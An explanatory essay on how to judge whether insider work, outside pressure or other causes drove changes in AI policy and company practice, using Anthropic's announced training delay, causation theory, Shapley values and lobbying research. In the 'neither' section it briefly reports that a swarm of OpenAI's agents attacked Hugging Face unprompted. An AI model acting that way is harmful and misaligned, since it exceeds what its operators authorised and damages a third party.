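# Judging whether insiders, outside pressure or neither caused a change in AI policy or company practice

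## What it means to credit a change to inside work, outside pressure or neither

When a legislature passes an AI law or an AI company changes its practice, several groups have usually been asking for something similar, and more than one may later claim credit. People with access to the decision makers may have persuaded them. Campaigners may have put them under enough pressure to force a change. Both may have mattered, or the change may have had other causes. Working out which explanation is right is a problem in policy evaluation, and it is harder than news coverage makes it seem.

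For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (roughly, getting a model to act as people intend). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, a coalition had published a statement calling it unsafe, and protesters had gathered at its San Francisco offices on November 19, the day its shares began trading. On November 24, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, had reported fears among staff at both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it, and the shares rose about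 7%.

The researchers, the coalition, the protesters and the worried staff could each say that Anthropic acted because they pushed it to. The order of events rules out few explanations. The share price rose after the announcement, so the rise cannot have caused it, but an expectation that investors would approve could have. The November protest came too late to explain why Amodei favored slower progress, since he had already called for it in September, but it could have affected the length of the delay or the decision to announce it publicly. Knowing when Anthropic's leaders settled on the delay would help, but a newspaper reader knows only when they announced it. If they settled on it in early November, neither the statement nor the protest could have caused it, while a decision on the 27th would leave both possible.

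The protesters' demands also don't establish what caused the six-week delay. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build more capable successors) and had not asked for a delay.

### Inside work and outside pressure

Inside work is any attempt to change a decision through access to the people who make it, such as by briefing them privately, helping with drafting, or working in the company or government. Outside pressure is any attempt to change a decision by making it more damaging to them publicly, politically, legally or commercially, such as through a press campaign, a protest or an open letter.

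Political scientists draw a similar distinction between inside and outside lobbying. Tresch's encyclopedia entry *Outside Lobbying* defines inside lobbying as direct interaction with policymakers, through advisory boards, consultations or personal contacts, and outside lobbying as indirect influence through mobilising public opinion. Outside pressure in the sense above is somewhat broader, because it includes lawsuits and lost customers, which can change a company's behaviour even when the public pays no attention.

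"Inside work" and "outside pressure" describe actions, so it is a mistake to use them to classify organisations. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin, writing about consultation in British government, note that scholars have used "insider" and "outsider" for both a group's strategy and its status. The two can differ, as when a group with high status runs a press campaign or a protest group sends a memo. Policy & Politics' *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (2023), a summary of research on advocacy, likewise reports that an organisation's type does not dictate its strategy.

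People also confuse the distinction between inside work and outside pressure with other distinctions: whether the work is private or public, whether it aims at the executive or the legislature, and whether the institution pays the person doing it. Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety who argues that much of the work that matters is invisible, grants that such distinctions tend to line up in practice but don't have to. The exceptions include some of the most important cases.

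When employees organise in public, it can be hard to tell whether they are applying inside or outside pressure. In July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable general-purpose models, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. It is outside pressure on the US government, which does not employ the signatories. It is harder to tell what kind of pressure it puts on their own companies. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who can both get a hearing at work without an open letter. When Amodei used the phrase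 "pacing the frontier" in his September essay, he linked it to the statement. He may have been answering public pressure from employees, or using words that a colleague had already put to him in private.

Campaigners who brief members of parliament pose the same difficulty, because their work can count as both inside work and outside pressure. The campaign group ControlAI has documented briefings with more than 140 British lawmakers. Each meeting is inside work if the change in question is that member's own vote or signature. But as Charbel reads it, the plan is to brief enough members and build enough public pressure to force the government to act, and a hundred well-briefed backbenchers make it politically harder for a minister to refuse.

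The first step is to name the decision, and the second is to ask whether the effort gave the person who made it advice (inside work) or something to lose by refusing (outside pressure). The same briefing can be inside work on one decision and outside pressure on another. A researcher's private threat to resign is partly both, and it seems better to record it that way than to argue about the label.

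### What "neither" covers

"Neither" is the answer when the main causes of a change were not attempts to bring it about. Incidents are the obvious example. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names two things that convinced him to favour a slower pace, neither of which was arranged by campaigners. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

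Commercial interest can also lead a company to change its practice. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. A newly listed company may find it profitable to look careful. Competition for staff can also prompt a change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If one of them adopts it, a protest group that had been demanding the same thing may count this as a victory, even though the company acted mostly to compete for staff.

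Elections change who decides. A month after the US presidential election, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) described President Biden's executive order on AI as in peril, and Donald Trump revoked it on taking office. In Britain, by contrast, a new Labour government had mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's safety commitments. Officials and executives also have their own convictions, which sometimes go back years. Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, before Anthropic existed. Governments also copy each other. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, after California had enacted a law on the same subject, and California's example alone might explain much of New York's decision.

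The answer "neither" needs as much evidence as the other two, so it isn't a safe default. An official who has "always thought so" may have been persuaded by a briefing five years earlier. Decision makers also learn about incidents through other people. Amodei's description of the swarm links to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. If nobody had reconstructed what the agents did, the episode might have been mistaken for an ordinary security breach.

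Leicht, by contrast, argues that on many paths to seriously dangerous AI, moderate harms would come first and raise awareness anyway, so two years of advocacy may have added little to the chance of strong legislation. This is a counterfactual claim, about what would have happened without the effort in question if everything else had been free to respond. Leicht concedes that his argument is weaker if the harms don't arrive gradually.

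### Attribution and contribution

An effort contributed to a change if it was one of the causes. Attribution is a stronger claim about how much of the change was due to the effort. Advocates often claim attribution when they have evidence only of contribution.

Some made-up numbers show the gap. Suppose that Anthropic had a 60% chance of announcing a delay in November without the statement and the protest, and a 70% chance with them. The campaign then raised the chance by ten points. Given that the delay did happen, the share to attribute to the campaign is

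(0.70 − 0.60) / 0.70 ≈ 14%,

assuming that the campaign never put Anthropic off a delay it would otherwise have made. If the chance without the campaign was only 20%, the share is about 71%. In both cases the campaign contributed. The size of the credit turns almost wholly on the chance without the campaign, which nobody observed.

The two ideas can also conflict. Suppose the staff inside would have secured the delay on their own, and so would the critics outside. Removing just one group would not have prevented the delay, so by a simple with-and-without test neither made any difference. Yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused it. Having two or more causes, each enough to produce the result, is called overdetermination. It is a real possibility whenever inside work and outside pressure push in the same direction.

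Sometimes it makes sense to split a change into parts and assign credit for each separately. *Lobbying, inside and out* is a formal model in which a politician chooses the scope of a reform while one interest group pushes for change and another defends the status quo. The groups use inside lobbying to bias the content of the proposal and outside lobbying to affect whether it succeeds. If real politics works similarly, different people may deserve credit for a law's content and for its passage. The model also links heavy spending on inside lobbying to compromise, which reflects the influence of the group that wanted no reform. So the effects of inside work may include clauses that are missing from the final text.

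The value of a share of the credit also depends on how much the change achieved. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this slightly too low. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland estimates that this rule, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. On those figures, although the training delay got the headlines, all of the credit for it is worth less than a third of the credit for the waiting period.

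### Why clean evidence is scarce

There are too few cases for luck to average out. In December 2024, Leicht covered nearly two years of attempts to regulate frontier AI, from California to France, in five bullet points. The record has grown since, but there are still few frontier companies and few governments with serious AI laws.

The efforts also overlap. In one week in November, Anthropic faced the statement, the protest and the report on its staff's fears, on top of whatever employees, investors and officials were telling it in private. Nobody could change one of these and keep the rest the same to see what difference it made.

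Advocates choose campaign targets that look vulnerable or ready to change, rather than choosing at random. The organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic unsafe, said they singled it out because it was the only company among its rivals to present itself as an AI safety company. That same reputation is a reason to expect Anthropic to slow down without outside pressure. Comparing companies that faced such statements with companies that didn't would therefore credit the statements with some changes the targets were already inclined to make. Inside work has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because officials tend to meet with people they already partly agree with.

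Meetings are mostly secret, and even a decisive memo may leave no public record. Outside pressure has to be visible to work, so it leaves a record whether or not it succeeds. The public evidence therefore favours campaigns. Secrecy also lets people claim that a conversation was decisive when no one can check.

Most of the witnesses also have a stake in how the change is explained. Amodei was speaking eleven days after his company's stock market debut. Admitting that protesters had forced the delay would have invited more protests, and blaming an incident would have alarmed customers. His account may still be true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by a newsletter writer often critical of Anthropic, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the business, but adds that at other times events force its hand "in ways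 that are not obvious".

Campaigners also have a stake in who gets credit. On the day the critics' statement appeared, the Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the center as joining a coalition of signatories. Six days later, when the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, that the center had led the coalition. Both accounts can be true, but someone who had read only the press release would not have known whose campaign it was, even though the whole effort was public.

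### What depends on the answer

Funders and campaigners use these judgments about what has worked to decide where to put money and people, whether or not the evidence is good. Leicht judged that the AI safety institutes, government bodies that build expertise on advanced models, were the main success of the period he reviewed. He thought advocates might have done better to build and protect such institutions than to press early for binding rules. Charbel thinks a few people in the French executive matter more than the parliament, and so spends the available time on them. With three times the staff, Charbel would assign a third of them to briefing legislators.

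Mistakes are costly in both directions. If protesters get the credit for a delay that staff had already won, funders will pay for more protests and perhaps for some needless hostility. If the staff get the credit for a concession that only public anger made possible, funders will pay for access to people who would not otherwise have given way. Research on lobbying offers no shortcut. De Bruycker and Beyers, in *Lobbying strategies and success*, a study of European Union legislation, found outside lobbying to be inherently neither more nor less successful than inside lobbying. It has to be worked out case by case, and the order of the work matters, because a vivid story heard early tends to crowd out the alternatives:

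1. State exactly what changed and when, and estimate what would have happened without the effort.
2. Set a starting estimate from research on how often lobbying and campaigns succeed, before going into the details of the case.
3. List the rival explanations and test each against evidence about the steps that led to the decision.
4. Trace the wording of the law or policy back to earlier documents.
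5. Weigh interviews, memoirs, leaks and court records by what each source was in a position to know.
6. Discount what people say about their own influence.
7. Compare states or countries that faced the same pressure and responded differently.

Company reversals, voluntary commitments and summit declarations each make these steps difficult in a different way, and funders usually have to decide before anyone has completed the steps.

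## Stating what changed and what would have happened otherwise

"The law passed" is too vague an outcome to credit to anyone. It covers at least four questions: whether any law passed, when it passed, how strong it was, and whether anyone carried it out. Different people may have determined the answer to each.

Suppose a state passes a law that makes AI developers publish their safety tests. A senator had wanted the law for years and would probably have got it passed eventually. A newspaper investigation led the senate's leaders to hold the vote a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Company lobbyists fought the bill, but they also persuaded the drafters to halve the fines, so they have the best claim to have caused the size of the fines. Two years later, the regulator enforces the law mostly because its new director cares about it.

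The philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory at first defined causes by asking only whether one event would have occurred without another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts that he later widened the question to whether, when and how an event occurs.

Adding "rather than" to a question about why something changed makes clear which alternative is meant. "Why did Anthropic delay training its next model?" could mean why it delayed rather than carrying on, why it chose at least six weeks rather than six months, or why it announced the delay rather than keeping quiet.

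A change can be split too finely. The test in the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal law, is whether a harm would otherwise have happened in exactly the way it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* objects that if the description is fine enough, everything seems to become a cause of everything else. For example, a clerk who moved a comma in a law would count as having changed it. It seems sensible to ignore differences that nobody would have paid to get.

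Whether anyone carried out the law needs a separate answer, even when the other three look settled. For example, people who helped get President Biden's executive order on AI signed deserve credit only for what agencies did under it before Donald Trump revoked it, and for anything that outlasted it.

### The but-for test

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The equivalent question for policy is whether the minister would have signed without the briefing, or whether the company would have backed down without the protest.

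The question of what would have happened otherwise is less definite than it sounds, because it depends on what would have taken the effort's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's legal entry uses the case of a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver. If that person had left it alone, the sea might have wrecked it anyway, or nobody might have thrown it in time or far enough. Similarly, without a given campaign, its staff might have done nothing for a year or joined another group, and its donors might have paid for a rival campaign. Its opponents would have responded too, and might have spent less if they had faced less opposition.

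Nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. Courts partly address this by sometimes asking whether the act changed the chance of the harm, rather than whether the harm would have happened without it. Lewis made a similar change for causes that work only by chance. He said an effect depends on such a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. This version suits politics, where a bill is rarely certain to pass or fail. The but-for test then means subtracting the probability of the outcome without the act from its probability with the act.

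The test also counts too many things as causes. England's defeat of the Spanish Armada depended on oxygen in the air, but no historian lists oxygen among the causes. A bill likewise depends on the people who print it. Lawyers sometimes narrow the question to the aspect of an act that interests them. When a falling tree hits a speeding train, they ask whether the speeding mattered, rather than whether the train would have been there if nobody had driven it. Similarly, to judge whether it mattered that insiders signed the staff statement on pacing AI development, we should compare it with the same statement signed by outsiders, rather than with no statement at all.

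The but-for test runs into more serious trouble when there are several causes.

A change is overdetermined when each of two causes was enough by itself to produce it. Under the but-for test, neither then counts as a cause. Courts reject that result when two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

In an example of **pre-emption**, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. Likewise, an adviser may persuade a chief executive to adopt a new policy two days before a newspaper exposé that would have forced the same change.

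Some causes produce a change only together. Suppose a committee has the votes for an AI law but no workable text, and a policy group has a text but no votes. If either had been absent, there would have been no law, so each gets full credit when we ask what would have happened without it. Both were causes, but adding their credit together would count the same law twice.

Pre-emption can be especially hard to spot. In another standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second doesn't fire after seeing the first shoot. A group that shelves a planned protest because someone else's memo has already worked is like the second assassin, and the only record of its plan may be in its own files.

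Legal theorists have proposed a replacement, the NESS test, under which something contributed to a result if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for that result. Each of the two joined fires passes, because each belongs to a set that would have burned the house down without the other fire. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down fails, because there is no house left for it to burn. The test is good for judging whether something contributed, but it doesn't measure how much, which people who claim credit usually want to know.

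### Dividing joint credit

Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing if nobody makes an effort, 30% with inside work alone, 20% with outside pressure alone and 70% with both. Together the two efforts raise the chance by 60 percentage points.

Removing each in turn gives:

- inside work: 70 − 20 = 50 points
- outside pressure: 70 − 30 = 40 points

These add to 90 points, but there are only 60 to share. Inside work would have added 20 points by itself and outside pressure 10. The other 30 appear only when both are present, so the removal method counts them twice.

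The Shapley value counts them once. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 and, as Hart notes in *Shapley Value* (2008), it has since found uses in economic and political models. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected worth to a coalition that forms at random. To work it out, line up the contributors in every possible order, record what each adds on joining, and take the average. With two contributors there are only two orders:

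| Who joins first | Inside work adds | Outside pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inside work | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Outside pressure | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The shares add to 60. Giving each effort what it would have achieved alone, plus half of the joint 30 points, produces the same shares, 20 + 15 = 35 and 10 + 15 = 25.

If the bill passes, "neither" also gets a share. Of the 70 points, 35 (50%) go to inside work, 25 (about 36%) to outside pressure and 10 (about 14%) to whatever would have passed the bill anyway. This assumes that neither effort ever causes a bill to fail that would otherwise have passed.

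Removal can also give too little credit in total. If the chances were 10% with neither effort, 60% with either one and 70% with both, removing either effort would lower the chance by only 10 points. The credits would then add up to 20 points, although the two efforts together raise the chance by 60. The Shapley shares would be 30 points each. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the extreme case of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. Without one of them, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so removal gives each man no credit, while the Shapley value gives each man half.

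Sempere argues for the method because it is the only one that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the total. Contributors who make the same difference must get the same share, and one who never makes any difference must get nothing. A contributor's share in two projects taken together must equal the sum of the shares in each. These requirements are reasonable for dividing a prize, but they don't show that each contributor caused exactly that much of the result. The 30 joint points came from the combination, and splitting them equally is a convention.

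### What the shares leave open

The four probabilities are guesses. The bill came up once, with both efforts under way, and it passed. Nobody observed the other three situations, and one success isn't enough to tell whether the chance was 70% or 95%. Small disagreements about these probabilities can reverse the ranking. If outside pressure alone would have given the bill a 40% chance instead of 20%, inside work's share falls to (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points and outside pressure's rises to (30 + 40) / 2 = 35. An evaluator can at least try high and low values for each probability, and decline to rank the efforts if the order keeps changing. Past cases can narrow the range, as can likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a piece of evidence is under rival explanations.

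The split of credit also depends on how the analyst lists the players. Suppose the outside pressure came from a newspaper and a protest group, and neither had any effect without the other. Counting them separately makes three players, who can join in six orders. Inside work adds 20 points if it joins first or second and 50 if it joins last, which averages 30 across the six orders. The newspaper and the protest group get 15 each, so outside pressure's total rises from 25 points to 30 even though the events are the same.

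Another option is to keep the original two efforts and add the bill's sponsor, without whom the bill had no chance. The sponsor then gets 35 of the 70 points, inside work 20 and outside pressure 15. Sempere found the same sensitivity to who is counted in an imaginary vaccination drive, where a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 extra people. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one player, and about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that all had to act. It is best to settle the list of players before doing the arithmetic, and to explain why others were left out. Long lists soon become unmanageable, as ten players already need 1,024 separate probabilities.

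A Shapley share is also not enough to decide what to do next. In the bill example, a funder who pays for outside pressure adds 40 points if the inside work goes ahead and 10 if it doesn't. The Shapley share of 25 is wrong in both cases. It also describes the whole campaign, and an extra dollar may add nothing if the campaign already has enough money.

This last problem has been the main subject of a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with limited resources. Sempere had argued for using Shapley values to make decisions as well as to divide credit. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and can either jointly fund a project worth 15 units or each fund a separate project worth 10. If both give to the joint project, each can claim all 15 units by the removal method, so two donors trying to maximize their own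 credit may produce 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each would get credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, compared with 10 from a separate one, so both would have reason to choose the separate projects.

The advice is wrong, though, if Bob has already paid into the joint project. Alice's money will then produce 15 units there and 10 elsewhere, and halving the 15 would lead her to choose the worse option.

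The philosopher Derek Parfit had made much the same point in 1984 against a simpler rule, which divides the total equally among everyone who took part. Suppose four people can together save a hundred lives, but the mission fails if any of them leaves, and one of them could instead save fifty other lives alone. An equal share of the joint mission is only 25 lives, so the rule recommends leaving, and the hundred people die. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) treats this objection as decisive and accepts that the credits may add up to more than the total. If a debater wins with the votes of two of three judges, the debater and both of those judges were each needed for the win, and on this view all three can have full credit without paradox.

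*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a forum post defending Shapley values, replies that other people's decisions are rarely so fixed. It argues that large funders watch and respond to each other year after year, so none of them can act as though it moved last. Its author takes up a condition proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, that Shapley values apply while the other parties' decisions are still "live".

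One critic in the comments tested this with a numerical example. Three groups can each try for the same success, worth 8 units. Each attempt costs 2 units and has an independent 50% chance of working. After costs, one attempt is worth 4 − 2 = 2, two are worth 6 − 4 = 2, and three are worth 7 − 6 = 1, so the third group should not take part. Yet when all three take part, each has a Shapley share of a third of a unit after costs, so all three would join if they followed a rule of joining whenever the share is positive. A defender answered that groups would compare the share with their other options rather than with zero, but that helps only if their other options are good. The post's author eventually conceded to another commenter that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, but maintained that the problem of cooperation remained.

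A reader of the 2026 essay suggested that the two camps are answering different questions, one about dividing credit and one about choosing what to do. That seems right, and it settles most of the dispute here. Someone judging a finished campaign can use Shapley shares to stop several groups from claiming the same 30 points, but a funder deciding what to pay for needs to know what difference the payment will make.

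### Degree of responsibility

Sometimes the probabilities are too uncertain to be worth writing down, but the rules of the decision are clear. Votes are the obvious case. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that needs only the rules and the facts. Find the smallest number of other things, N, that would have to change before the outcome hinged on the act in question. The act's degree of responsibility is then

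1 / (N + 1).

If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, no one else has to switch, so each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1, and the five who voted the other way have 0.

The measure also applies to a group that changes several votes. Suppose a briefing won over three of the eleven voters. In the 11–0 vote, three other voters would have had to defect to make those three votes decisive, so the briefing's degree of responsibility is 1/4. In the 6–5 vote, it is 1 because no other defections were needed.

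Degree of responsibility measures how close someone came to being decisive, which may be what a group wants to know when it asks whether its work mattered. The figures aren't shares of the credit, since the six people who voted for the winner in the 6–5 vote each have a degree of 1, which adds up to 6. Dividing the credit among those who voted for the winner would give each of them 1/6 after that vote and 1/11 after the 11–0 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that the measure doesn't behave like a probability, even though it runs from 0 to 1.

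The answer still depends on how the evaluator describes the case. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the broken bottle if the only way to make her throw decisive is to suppose that Billy doesn't throw. If they also allow Billy to throw and miss, her degree becomes 1. Billy gets 0 in both versions, so the measure handles pre-emption better than the but-for test.

Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty by averaging. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of *blame* of 1/10, because that is the responsibility each could expect to bear. An evaluator can average in the same way after the event. If a campaign is equally likely to have been indispensable (1) or one of two sufficient causes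 (1/2), its expected degree of responsibility is 0.75.

### When someone else would have done it

Suppose a safety researcher takes a job in a minister's office and raises the chance of a good AI bill by 20 percentage points. If the next candidate would have raised it by 15, hiring this researcher added 5 points. A full comparison also includes what each of them would have done without the job. Almost nobody has that information, but a rough guess at the runner-up's effect is better than assuming the job would have gone unfilled.

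Shapley values can be rather strange when people are replaceable. Sempere considers a job whose holder will produce 100 units of good, and three equally qualified applicants with nothing else to do. Removing any one applicant changes nothing. The employer's Shapley value is 75 units, and each applicant's is about 8.3, including the two who never got the job. That might be a fair way to reward applicants for being available, but it describes poorly who did the work.

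Campaigns have a similar problem when too many people join. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand wounded men. The cart is full when one more person arrives with a pint. If the latecomer pours it in, a pint overflows, and the men would then have drunk just as much without any one contributor's pint. Parfit calls such a group too large. The latecomer had no reason to pour, because he could see that the cart was full, but the others did have a reason, because they couldn't have known that anyone else would come.

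A campaign that turns out to have been redundant was not necessarily a mistake. A group that wrote to a minister when nobody else had done so made a reasonable bet, even if five other groups wrote later that week. The thousandth signatory of an open letter has a weaker case, unless the number of signatures persuaded the minister.

*Reasons and Persons* argued that in cases like this we have to consider what people do together, not only the effects of each act. Parfit later wrote that "the mistake was mine" and withdrew the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988).

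### Hastening a change

Many political efforts bring forward something that was coming anyway. This is often true of pre-emption when the alternative cause is slow. For example, an exposé would have forced a policy in March if something else had not brought it about in January. Some courts require a cause to have made the harm happen sooner. That test makes sense for house fires, but for policy it is more useful to ask how much sooner the change happened.

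Suppose a state passes an AI law this year that, without a campaign, would have failed this year and then had a 25% chance of passing in each following year. On average, the law would have passed four years later (1 / 0.25), so the campaign gets credit for about four years of the law's effects rather than all of them. If the yearly chance were 80%, because neighbouring states had already acted, the figure would be 15 months. These averages assume that the chance stays the same from year to year, and it often doesn't. An election can end a law's chances, so a law that seemed to pass only a year early might otherwise never have passed.

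Delays are the opposite case. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined heavy rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February. The February fire would not have happened without the rain, but few people would say the rain caused it. The rain caused the delay, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactual theories explains. Similarly, opponents who hold up a bill for a year may shape everything about the version that finally passes without causing there to be a law.

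### Preventing something worse

Efforts are hardest to credit when nothing seems to have happened afterward. A group may have kept a damaging amendment out of a bill, or persuaded a company not to drop a safety commitment. The same calculation applies. If the amendment had a 40% chance of passing without the group's work and a 15% chance with it, the work lowered that chance by 25 percentage points, even though the law reads as it would have if nobody had proposed the amendment.

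Some of this work is indirect, such as persuading a trade association not to oppose a bill that its opposition would have blocked. Courts often treat someone who keeps a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer as having caused the drowning. By the same reasoning, the person who persuaded the association can be a cause of the law.

A story about prevention can be false as a whole even when each step is true. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking lets the hiker walk on. It would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on, although Lewis was willing to say it. Similarly, an industry campaign to repeal a law might alarm the law's supporters into organising, and they save it. It would be wrong to conclude that the campaign saved the law, because the law would have been at least as safe without it. Comparing the outcome directly with what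 would have happened without the first event avoids this mistake.

A claim to have stopped something also needs evidence that it was coming, such as a draft containing the clause, a count of the votes for it, or a memo proposing that the company drop the commitment. Without such evidence, the 40% is a guess by someone with a reason to make it high.

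## Setting a starting estimate from research on lobbying and interest groups

When a campaign asks for a law and the law passes, the first explanation people hear is often the campaign's own. Setting a starting estimate beforehand gives some protection against being swayed by it. The estimate comes from a base rate, which is how often changes of this kind follow, or result from, efforts of this kind. Research gives fairly good figures for how often change follows lobbying, but much rougher ones for how often lobbying causes it.

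The starting estimate matters because the evidence in a single case is rarely strong enough to outweigh it. Suppose a leaked memo is three times as likely to exist if a campaign caused a law as if it didn't. Someone who started with a 30% estimate that the campaign caused the law (odds of 3 to 7) should move to odds of 9 to 7, or about 56%. Someone who started at 5% (1 to 19) should move to 3 to 19, or about 14%.

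### How often anything changes

The best figures come from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Political scientists had often studied well-publicised fights or issues near the end of the policy process, which probably makes change look more common than it is. Baumgartner and colleagues wanted a random sample of the issues Washington lobbyists were working on. They drew organisations from the reports that American lobbyists must file, giving more active ones a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays for clinical social work in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed the issues for about four years.

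| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

So policy had changed on 31% of the issues after two years and on 41% after four.

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, started from opinion polls instead. They took 1,779 poll questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that it did so in 588 cases, or 33%.

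The four-year rate is between a third and about two-fifths in both samples, which is reassuring because they have little in common. A rate this high also means that a group with no influence could claim many victories. If it backed thirty of the polled proposals at random, about ten would become policy within four years.

### How much resources matter

Baumgartner and colleagues also asked whether the side with more money, staff or members tended to win. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together. The side with more of a resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance. According to a description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

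It would be a mistake to conclude that lobbying does nothing. When a strong group pushes for a change, other strong groups tend to mobilise against it, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Two well-funded sides may cancel each other out, although either would have done much better if the other had stayed at home. Rich and poor groups also join forces. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a tax on calls paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups to give it a human face. Since everyone on a side gets the same result, such alliances hide whatever advantage money brings. (The tax survived, despite the alliance.)

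Resources show a modest effect when each side is compared with its opponents. Among those seeking change, the chance of getting at least some change within two years was 17% for sides at the 20th percentile of resources relative to their opponents, and 32% for sides at the 80th. After four years, Baumgartner and colleagues found no significant relationship. This may mean that resources mostly bring forward changes that were coming anyway.

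The White House made a much larger difference than any lobby. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and 29% if it was. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials. In one case, drug companies opposed a measure to allow cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa. Its supporters included ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists. The companies had more resources, and Congress dropped the measure from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it in place by executive order. To know whether ACT UP deserves credit, we'd have to find out why Clinton supported the measure.

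Attempts to change how people see an issue, a large part of outside pressure, rarely succeeded. Only four of the issues studied were reframed at all, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010).

Lobbying can be worth paying for even when it has little influence. If a company expects a bill to cost it $500 million, cutting the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point saves it $5 million on average, so it could sensibly spend $2 million on lobbying to achieve that. Heavy spending is therefore a sign that a lot is at stake, but poor evidence that the spender decided the outcome.

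### The dispute over who gets their way

Gilens and Page tried to separate the influence of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans (at the 90th percentile of income) and organised interest groups. They counted how many powerful interest groups favoured or opposed each proposal, giving less weight to each additional group. When middle-income and affluent Americans were both held neutral, a proposal had a 16% chance of being adopted if five powerful groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47% chance if groups were strongly in favour. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from low to high. The wishes of middle-income Americans made almost no difference.

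The last finding got the most press coverage, but it has the weakest support. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. Bashir tested the method on simulated data. When middle-income people had about half as much influence as the affluent, the method still estimated middle-income influence at essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials.

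A simpler approach is to count how often each group wins. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien also begin this way in *When do the Rich Win?* Bashir found that the middle-income group got its way in 47% of the 185 cases in which the rich and middle-income groups were on opposite sides. A newer critique, discussed in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), also holds that the data cannot support headlines such as "Rich people rule!"

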